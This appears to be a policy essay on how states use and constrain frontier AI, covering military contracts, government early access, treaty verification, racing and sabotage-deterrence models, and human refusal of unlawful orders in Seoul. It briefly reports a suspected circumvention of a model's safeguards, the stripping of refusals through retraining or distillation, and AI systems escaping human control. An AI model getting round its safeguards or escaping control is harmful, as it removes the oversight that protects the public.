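# Institutional constraints on states and militaries developing frontier AI

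## How states use and direct frontier AI, and what ordinary regulation leaves out

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 these include OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which can write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A developer makes such a model in a training run, which uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Compute is the amount of processing this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The run produces a very large set of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or alter it, for instance by training it further until it stops refusing certain requests.

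Private companies train nearly all frontier AI models. Governments and armed forces buy them, increasingly direct the firms that make them, and may come to own some of the work. Institutional constraints are the laws, contracts, oversight bodies, technical limits and international agreements that could restrict what a government builds or does with frontier AI. They are needed because rival states fear one another's systems, and citizens have reason to fear what their own government could do with the technology. Rules written for AI companies do little to address either fear, because they mostly don't cover the state's military and security work.

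### Four forms of state involvement

Governments most commonly buy access to frontier AI. The company trains the model and decides what to train next, and the government pays to use it, sometimes through a copy installed on its own network. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency, to offer Claude at a 40% discount to all three federal branches and to state, local, tribal and territorial governments, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. Agencies pay by usage, with no minimum commitment. At the time, Anthropic was barred from military contracts over limits it had put on military use, and a federal appeals court had upheld the ban on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

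A state can also direct a developer it does not own. In the summer of 2026 the US government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, as De Mooy recounts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). According to *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a commentary in The Cairo Review, officials believed someone had found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, the publicly available version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. They offered no public evidence, and Anthropic maintained that the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions. Cloud providers, intelligence agencies and White House officials seem to have improvised the decision, and it remains unclear who has the authority to make the next one.

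China routinely directs private AI labs in this way. The Cairo Review uses the term "state steering" for how Beijing shapes what they do through model registration, data rules, procurement, the allocation of compute and party channels inside firms. Because Beijing has so many ways to influence companies, it has less need to seize one, and a seizure could drive away the researchers who make the company valuable.

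Ownership goes further, with the state employing the researchers, controlling the chips and holding the weights. No government has publicly acknowledged owning a project at the frontier. Abu Dhabi's state-run Technology Innovation Institute trains the Falcon models, but these trail the leading models. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by President Trump on 5 June, allows US national security agencies to develop AI internally where security or mission needs rule out a commercial product. The Cairo Review predicts that the US will keep the labs in private hands under growing public control and reserve outright nationalisation for a crisis.

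Finally, several states could build or govern a frontier project together, though none do yet. The closest example is probably EuroHPC, through which the EU and participating European countries jointly buy and run supercomputers that researchers and firms can use to train models. It does not give its members shared authority over a frontier model.

### Military use in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented buyer is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In July 2025 it signed contracts with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). The terms were not public for more than a year. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, drew on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted,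 that the news outlet The Intercept had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Each contract was worth up to $200 million and committed the company to building prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". Those prototypes became the basis of the tools now running on the Pentagon's classified networks.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and describes the purpose as "lawful operational use". The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which handles secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for a grade above it (Breaking Defense, 2026).

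The defence journal War on the Rocks describes the change as growth from one authorised vendor to eight, which is roughly right but simplifies what happened. OpenAI and SpaceX already had tools in the department before May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026), and a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight were still finalising details. Several of them mainly sell chips or cloud computing, so the eight vendors do not offer eight competing frontier models. But the Pentagon had earlier depended on Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model", in remarks that Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). By September, Michael estimated that about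 90% of classified work had already moved to other suppliers.

Outside the classified networks, the Pentagon runs a platform called GenAI.mil for everyday work. The War Department claimed 1.3 million users in the platform's first five months and "hundreds of thousands" of deployed agents, meaning AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on it at the end of August, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). But one official told Vincent that he could not build agents on the platform, and that he could do in twenty minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems.

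Wartime use is harder to establish. War on the Rocks states that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Claude ran inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, and helped generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days. This account comes from a commentary, not an official source, and it doesn't report how many of the thousand targets Claude itself proposed, how many officers rejected, or how long anyone spent checking each one. The commentary's only accuracy figures date from 2024, when Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Because these figures measure object recognition before the war, they are weak evidence of how good the target lists were.

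Even less is publicly known about the US raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, mentions reports that Claude played a part. According to The Cipher Brief, Michael complained at a Senate hearing in May that Anthropic had asked whether the military had used its software inappropriately in the raid, but he did not describe the use. At the same hearing, Senator Joni Ernst put the Pentagon's budget request for its autonomous warfare group at $55 billion for fiscal 2027, up from $225 million the year before. Congress may grant only part of that, but the request shows that the military is planning for far more than document search.

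Far less is public about China. In November 2024 Reuters described a paper in which Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, adapted an openly available model from the American company Meta into a tool for military questions called ChatBIT. They did not say whether anyone had put it into service. American officials make broader claims. Michael told the May hearing that Chinese developers copy American models by "distilling" them, or training a cheaper model on a stronger one's output, and then strip out the safeguards. The White House memorandum describes rivals as deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight, but cites no evidence. Both claims come from a government that competes with China and has a budget to defend. The public record does not establish which models the Chinese military runs on its classified networks,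 what terms it sets for the companies that supply them, or whether it has used a frontier model in an operation. China has also had no lawsuit like the one that forced the release of the American contracts. The safe assumption for an American planner is that Chinese use is extensive, but the lack of public information cannot confirm it.

### Early access to new models

Some US agencies may now see frontier models before most customers do. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up the arrangement on 2 June. Agencies led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the signals intelligence service) and the cybersecurity agency CISA write classified tests for hacking ability. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".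 A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".

Press accounts often shorten this to 30 days before public release, as CBS News did in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The difference matters because developers often release a powerful model to a small group of companies first, and the government's window opens before that limited release. The order also bars reading its provisions on model access as authority for any compulsory licence or preclearance, so on paper a company can decline.

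Although the process is formally voluntary, De Mooy argues that it ran on government pressure in its first two months, with labs likely judging that resistance would hurt them more than compliance. The administration finalised the detailed framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to all the models but did not say which companies were taking part, as DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not confirm that any developer had yet handed over an unreleased model, and the White House has told developers that the programme excludes models with publicly downloadable weights, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*.

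The columnist of Semafor's *View* defends the secrecy, thinking that there is not yet much of a method to hide and that an early look at hacking tools is worth keeping private anyway. De Mooy accepts review before release but not the secrecy around it. She cites export-control rules, which have for decades published their thresholds, such as the key length at which encryption software needs review, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The precedent is a good one, and it shows that a state can keep its tests secret while disclosing who must take them.

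The order does very little to constrain the state. It concerns what a company's model can do and how long the government may examine it before others get access. The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality and use, but the order doesn't define them or limit what an agency may do with a model after release. The NSA helps write the tests and decides which models they flag, but it also wants those models for its own work, which includes breaking into foreign networks.

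### Why company regulation stops short of the state

Europe has gone furthest in regulating AI companies, but Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not its owner, so it covers a private contractor building a targeting system as well as a ministry. A company that sells the same system to hospitals and an army must still comply with the Act, but the army's own use of the system is excluded. The Act covers police work, with exceptions, so a police force that uses face recognition to search a crowd must comply, while an intelligence service running the same software for national security need not. The exclusion rests on the EU's founding treaty, which leaves national security to each member state.

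The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its own treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to national security activities, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights obligations, and democratic institutions. Despite these exclusions, constitutions, human rights treaties and the law of armed conflict still bind armed forces. The exclusions remove the safeguards that the newer AI rules add, such as risk assessments, technical documentation and a regulator with power to demand them.

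Governments have reasons for these carve-outs. A published evaluation of a military model would show an enemy where it fails, and civilian regulators usually lack the clearances and expertise to judge such a model. But classification also removes most of what makes regulation work on companies, because it withholds the information that inspectors, reporters and injured parties need to act. Forethought points out that government contracts often require suppliers to keep no record of what users type, so suppliers see little more. In July, Senator Warren's office faulted the Pentagon for failing to tell Congress and the public how it uses these tools (*Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026).

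Cleared inspectors could in principle get around secrecy, but a harder problem is that the government is regulating itself. A fine on a defence ministry moves money from one public account to another, and an executive can replace its own rules when they are inconvenient. Trump did so in June, when his memorandum rescinded the previous administration's national security directive on AI. The new memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance, requires respect for constitutional rights and holds commanders accountable for both. But it also provides for a classified annex and creates no right enforceable in court. Agency heads may grant a supplier that has breached the policy an exemption of up to a year, which they report to two of the president's own assistants. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the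 civil-liberties language as lip service. That may be too harsh on the wording, but War on the Rocks, which favours faster adoption, similarly found that the memorandum calls for reliable and controllable AI without assigning an office or funding to ensure it.

### Limits on developing AI and limits on using it

A constraint can apply to what a state trains or to what it does with a finished model. The EU's rules for companies include both kinds. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must then do extra testing and reporting. The Act also bans certain uses, such as social scoring, regardless of the model's size.

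For states, the distinction between limiting development and limiting use matters mainly because of what outsiders can observe. Frontier training needs buildings, chips and electricity on a scale that is hard to conceal completely, so a limit on development gives outsiders something to count. Such a limit is also blunt, because the same training run produces a model that can plan supply routes, find software flaws or rank targets. A limit on use can be far more precise, for example by allowing logistics and forbidding targeting. But use happens on closed networks, and the limit lasts only as long as someone with the power to object can see it being broken. A state that holds the weights can also retrain the model, which may remove even the refusals built into it.

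Within a state, legislatures, courts, inspectors and officials can constrain the executive. They can reach both training and use, if they can get access to secret information. Suppliers can constrain a state through contract terms, refusals to sell and the behaviour they train into their models. The June memorandum deliberately weakens this constraint by instructing agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially alter a system that the armed forces depend on. States can also constrain one another through agreements, warnings and inspections, which are more likely to reach data centres than what soldiers type into a classified terminal. Which of these constraints are available depends on the form of the state's involvement. Once a government owns its developer, no supplier is left to refuse it, and any restraint has to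 come from its own institutions or from other states.

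## Why rival states do not trust each other's restraint

A government that limits its AI work takes a risk if its rivals do not do the same. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state that holds back alone may lose its position without making the world much safer, since a badly secured system built elsewhere could still help terrorists or escape human control. They find this worry in both leading AI powers. Lobbyists in Washington argued that strict safety rules would hand the American lead to China. The Chinese government retreated from its own stricter proposals amid talk that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security.

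Rival states can face what political scientists call a security dilemma: what one state does to make itself safer leaves another less safe, even if neither wants a fight. Frontier AI makes the dilemma worse because its benefits and dangers come from the same systems. A model that finds flaws in software helps a government repair its own networks and break into other people's. A rival that sees a large training run cannot tell which use the government has in mind, and the government may well intend both. Giving up dangerous capabilities can also mean giving up useful ones. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications, and that states that would like to curb a military competition don't want to lose the civilian ones.

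### Why a bargain that suits both sides can fail

War is destructive, so there should always be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Mutual fear does not by itself explain why states fail to reach one. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops rational governments from finding one, and gave two main answers.

One reason is private information. Each government knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate or hide them. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate, because Russia had no reason to believe a boast, and a convincing account of the Japanese plan would have helped Russia defeat it. A state with a powerful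 secret AI model would have the same difficulty. If it demonstrated a new way into a rival's networks, the rival would learn what to fix.

The other answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but at least one of them would later have a reason to break it. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other the first time is killed.

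The same problem can cause a preventive war when power is shifting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that states A and B dispute something worth 1 a year forever, and that each values a gain next year at 90% of the same gain this year. The stake is worth 10 today. If A has an even chance of winning a war now, and fighting would do B 0.5 worth of damage, war now is worth 4.5 to B. Next year A's chance of winning will rise to 80%. From then on A can demand 0.85 of the yearly stake, because B would rather accept the remaining 0.15 than fight. Even if A lets B have everything in the first year, peace is worth only 2.35 to B, so B attacks now. If A's chance were to rise only to 55%, peace could be worth 4.6 to B, and a deal would be possible.

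A state that is growing stronger might promise its rival to ask for less later, but nobody could hold it to the promise. The rival fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept once the other state is stronger, even if it doesn't think that state is wicked or expect it to attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. It considers this commitment problem the more dangerous of the two.

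The danger depends on how large and sudden an advantage AI would give, which nobody knows. In the example, the two sides could still reach a deal with a shift of five percentage points, but not with one of thirty. There is also historical reason for some caution about the theory, since Fearon himself doubts that fear of a rising Russia was enough to cause the First World War, though he thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk war.

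### When cheating pays

Suppose two states do sign a limit on AI development. Whether one of them keeps to it depends partly on what it could gain by cheating. Let G be the gain from cheating undetected, L the loss if caught, and p the chance that others detect the cheating in time to do something about it. If complying is worth zero, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. The state complies when this is negative, which means when

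p > G / (G + L).

Suppose a state gains G = 9 if it breaks an AI treaty undetected and loses L = 3 if it is caught. To deter it, the probability of detection, p, must be above 0.75. If other states can raise the penalty to L = 9, p need only be above 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, since no one has measured what a state would gain by breaking such a treaty. But they show that stronger punishment can partly replace inspection, and that a very large G requires a p close to 1 unless the penalty grows too.

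Treaty sceptics doubt that the penalty L would be large in practice. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US defence think tank, argues that Washington is reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps observing agreements its opponents have abandoned. If so, a state considering cheating may expect a penalty of 1 even when the treaty specifies 9, and p would have to exceed 0.9 to deter cheating. A War on the Rocks analysis of past agreements is more optimistic. It finds that arms control has been possible in tense periods too, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. Both claims can be true, because an agreement that fails to deter a violation may still survive it.

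The detection probability p should count only violations caught before breakout. Breakout is a rapid move from apparent compliance to the forbidden capability, made before others can respond. A state caught afterward already has the capability and may be strong enough to withstand the penalty. Suppose inspectors eventually discover 90% of violations, but only 60% before breakout. With G = 9 and L = 3, cheating would be worth −1.8 if p were 0.9, but the correct p is 0.6, which makes cheating worth +1.8. An inspection system could therefore find most violations and still fail to prevent them. If a late penalty would hurt, it can be subtracted from G for those cases, but it no longer takes the capability away.

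*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) derives a fuller version of this condition. In its model, one state may secretly invest in arms over many periods, with some chance of success in each. The other can reward it for not arming and withdraw the reward if it detects the investment. The deal holds if the reward at risk outweighs the temptation to arm, and the monitoring required rises with the speed of arming and the size of the advantage it brings. For example, a technically proficient state limited to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one limited to zero, because one more bomb would bring it a smaller advantage. By the same reasoning, an AI agreement that left each side with strong models would reduce the gain from a single illegal training run, although it would also leave more dangerous technology in use.

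The simple formula also leaves out false alarms. If inspectors often accuse a state that has complied, compliance is worth less to that state, and the deal becomes harder to sustain even if p looks good.

### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it did not set up an inspection system. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

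The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three official custodians, along with Britain and the United States, but it expanded its biological weapons programme anyway. In the early 1970s the government created Biopreparat, outwardly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, which employed thousands of people and worked on turning anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. The cover was plausible because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons.

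In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government said it suspected a weapons accident, but it could not inspect the site, and for years some American scientists found the Soviet explanation believable. Stronger evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist at Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. An American-led team visited Sverdlovsk that year and later showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

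In the formula, p was very low for more than a decade, and the veto helped keep L low. But not every state cheats on a treaty that has no inspections. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military value in disease. If a government thinks G is close to zero, almost any chance of detection is enough to deter it. The Soviet leadership evidently put G higher. Frontier AI looks more like the Soviet case, since the governments that lead in it describe it as a source of military advantage.

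States later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch a state determined to cheat but would put US biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk.

### Why inspections can be dangerous to the inspected

That objection is an instance of what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off. For an agreement to work, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to use what it has learned to attack or to arm more effectively. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

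In the same numerical example, inspections intrusive enough to raise p above 0.6 could also expose a state's defences. In that case, a penalty of 9 for cheating would still let the two sides agree on inspections that give a p between 0.5 and 0.6. With a penalty of 3, they would need a p above 0.75, which the inspected state could not safely allow. They would then reach no agreement, even though both would prefer one to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman show that without this trade-off between monitoring and security, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the states could add monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

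Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office that had concealed the earlier programmes. That office also guarded Saddam's life, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without this trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting the regime. Their evidence cannot prove this, since the Bush administration had other motives for removing Saddam. The claim that American officials misread his behaviour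 is much better supported, because captured recordings show him and his officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

Baker and colleagues note that an AI agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate with verification as a presumed violation, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does. Such a rule stops a state from hiding a violation by refusing inspection. But a government might also refuse because it fears exposing its model weights or military plans, and the rule would then presume it was cheating even if it had complied.

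The trade-off between verification and secrecy disappears where states can watch each other from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit aircraft and armies. Battleships took years to build, in yards that spies and journalists could observe, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. A factory for civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors inside the factories. Britain refused general inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had, which would have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

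Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, explains the naval treaty of 1922 differently, arguing that Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. The two accounts are compatible, since money can explain why the powers were ready to sign a treaty and the visibility of battleships can explain why it covered them.

The trade-off between verification and secrecy can also shrink. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections on their own territory either. In the second round of talks, the negotiators gave inspectors access to a single missile factory and designed a sensor that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned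 type without revealing the details of other missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than protecting secrets, and the two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

A frontier data centre is large and hard to hide, like the battleship, but as with the aircraft factory, its appearance doesn't reveal what is happening inside, in this case what the chips are computing. Inspectors who check may get close to the weights and training methods, which a rival would like to copy. Leicht thinks this makes verified limits too politically difficult for both the United States and China at present, and that technical progress has made verification more feasible without making suspicious governments trust it. The missile sensor example suggests that better tools can change such judgements, which is why much technical research looks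 for ways to check claims about a training run without exposing the model.

Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest sometimes opens the way to agreements between enemies, according to the New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). The historical cases are persuasive but selective evidence for the trade-off. The three arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases show that the trade-off got in the way of some attempts to stop that spending, but not that it caused the spending.

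### When knowing a rival's progress raises the risk

Even if inspections posed no risk to the inspected state, information might still do harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

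A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

If a team knows nobody's capability, including its own, cutting its safety s by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n equal teams. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en), so more rivals or more enmity mean less safety. If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

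When teams know how strong they are, they adjust. A weak team cuts precautions to have a chance. When everyone's capability is public, the leader looks at the gap to the second team: a large gap lets it be careful, while a close rival pushes it to take risks. Putting numbers into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and maximum capability | Nobody's capability known | Each knows only its own | All capabilities public |
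|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Total ignorance is safest in every row. In the last row, where enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, so more information is not always worse. Halving enmity reduces the risk considerably, which supports efforts to build trust or merge projects.

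The percentages depend on some strong assumptions. There is one finish line and one winner, so second place is worth nothing. Safety work always slows teams down at the same rate, though in practice some of it also makes a model more useful to its buyers. All teams hate each other equally, but none would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. They choose their safety levels once, and they cannot negotiate, spy or sabotage. The race is safest when nobody knows how close they are to powerful AI. That was plausible in 2013, but it no longer is, because developers now test their models constantly and publish many of the results.

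The result also gives no reason to avoid inspecting states for treaty compliance. The dangerous information in the model is about capability, or who is ahead. An inspector would mainly check whether a state had kept to an agreed limit, and the model contains no such agreement. The result does give a reason not to publish a ranking of states by capability in the process, though Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

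### Threatening sabotage instead of making an agreement

If states cannot agree on limits, they might deter each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. According to the center's AI Safety Newsletter, a state that builds superintelligence will either control it, and can then threaten its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Both outcomes are bad for the rivals, so they have reason to sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage alone may be enough to stop it.

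Sabotage of a rival's AI project could start with covert cyberattacks and escalate, in the extreme, to physical strikes on data centres. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that sabotage would work today because frontier data centres are large and hot, most labs have weak security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. The main trigger it proposes is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. It compares the threat of sabotage to US action against Iran's nuclear programme. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on disrupting a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't matter whether the victim can prove who did it.

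Iskander Rehman of the think tank RAND and his colleagues object that the threat may not deter, because a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in or defies the threat and is sabotaged. In the formula, L is then close to zero, so restraint would be the better choice only if detection were certain. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still help, because a defiant state would have to spend heavily on protection and others would learn its intentions from its defiance. A strike would also destroy chips that serve other customers, so L isn't quite zero. Still, most of this reply is about slowing a rival down. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* considers deterrence promising but likewise finds it implausible that deterrence would halt AI progress permanently.

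Misjudgement is a further danger. Rehman and his colleagues warn of attacks based on poor intelligence, and another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, warns of sudden advances that nobody saw coming. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence carries these risks, with or without MAIM. They think a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying the leaders. This is Fearon's commitment problem in its most dangerous form. They have a point, but a government that has publicly threatened sabotage would lose credibility by not acting, so it may act before it is sure of its evidence.

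The trigger itself is disputed. David Abecassis argues that recursion could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years, and that states could set earlier triggers if they could see more of each other's work. They also argue that a threat doesn't need an exact threshold. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring nuclear retaliation, and no rival has taken down its power grid. The comparison is imperfect because everyone notices when a power grid fails, but research inside a lab can move gradually from AI-assisted to fully automated, and an outsider might not know when that had happened.

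Over time, better security could undermine deterrence based on the threat of sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But much of the security that prevents sabotage also prevents theft of the model weights, and few governments would choose to leave those exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will give states some years to move to a more stable system based on verification. That system would again require inspections, and governments would still have to decide how much of their most valuable technology to let a rival see.

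## Replacing people who can refuse orders, and limits built into AI systems

A government that hides its best AI from rivals also hides it from most of its own citizens, who then have to trust their leaders not to use it against them. Until now that trust has rested partly on the fact that leaders need other people to carry out their orders. The people who fly helicopters, check legal paperwork and guard parliament can refuse, stall or tell a reporter. An AI system in the same job may do none of this unless its developers have trained it to.

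### Martial law in Seoul

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television, accusing opposition parties of harbouring "anti-state forces", as Regan, Seo and Bae report in *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence* (2026). The constitution lets the National Assembly demand an end to martial law, so Yoon sent soldiers and police to the Assembly. The Constitutional Court later found that he had told the army to force open the doors and remove the lawmakers before enough of them arrived to vote, according to the unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025).

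Many of the people who received such orders obeyed slowly or not at all. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) names several of them. The helicopters needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's approval to cross Seoul's airspace, and he refused three times because nobody would clearly tell him the purpose of the flight, which delayed them by 40 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had orders to bring the lawmakers out, told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. When a commander wanted to seize the election commission's servers, Colonel Yoon Bi-na and the six other members of her legal office objected. The president telephoned Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service, to demand help with arrests, and Hong did not carry out the order. At about one in the morning the Assembly voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and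 President Yoon agreed to lift it within six hours of declaring it.

It is hard to say how much of this outcome the refusals explain. The Constitutional Court credited both public resistance and the "passive execution of duties" by soldiers and police, and citizens and parliamentary staff had barricaded the building. Soldiers and police also obeyed many orders. Police sealed off the Assembly, so some members had to climb walls and others never got in. A lawmaker told The Korea Times (2024) that soldiers sent to the election commission lingered over instant noodles at a convenience store and left without the servers, but the court found that troops there had taken the phones of staff on duty and recorded the computer systems. Officers also had good reason afterwards to emphasise their reluctance. The airspace refusals are among the stronger evidence because Won gives times for them. The first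 came at 22:46, and the helicopters landed at 23:40.

The courts have since punished the leaders. Yoon lost his office in April 2025 and received a life sentence in February 2026, which he is appealing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). His former defence minister got 30 years. Prosecutions like these give officers more reason to refuse a doubtful order, because they know a judge may ask about it later. The threat of prosecution doesn't deter an AI system in this way, because it has no career or liberty to lose.

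Human refusal is still an unreliable safeguard. Won, who admires the officers, notes that the worst atrocities often happen because people carry out orders from the top. Soldiers can also disobey a lawful government, as they do in most military coups. A well-designed machine could conceivably do better than the average soldier, but someone has to decide which orders it will refuse.

### How automation could remove the check

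Most of the people Won names cleared flights, gave legal advice or located people, and did not need to fire a weapon or face a crowd. Software could take over much of this work long before robots could replace infantry. Whether that removes the check these people provided depends on whether designers build one into the software. A program managing Seoul's airspace might have approved the helicopters in a second, or it might have rejected the flight because no purpose was given, if its rules required one and nobody could override them.

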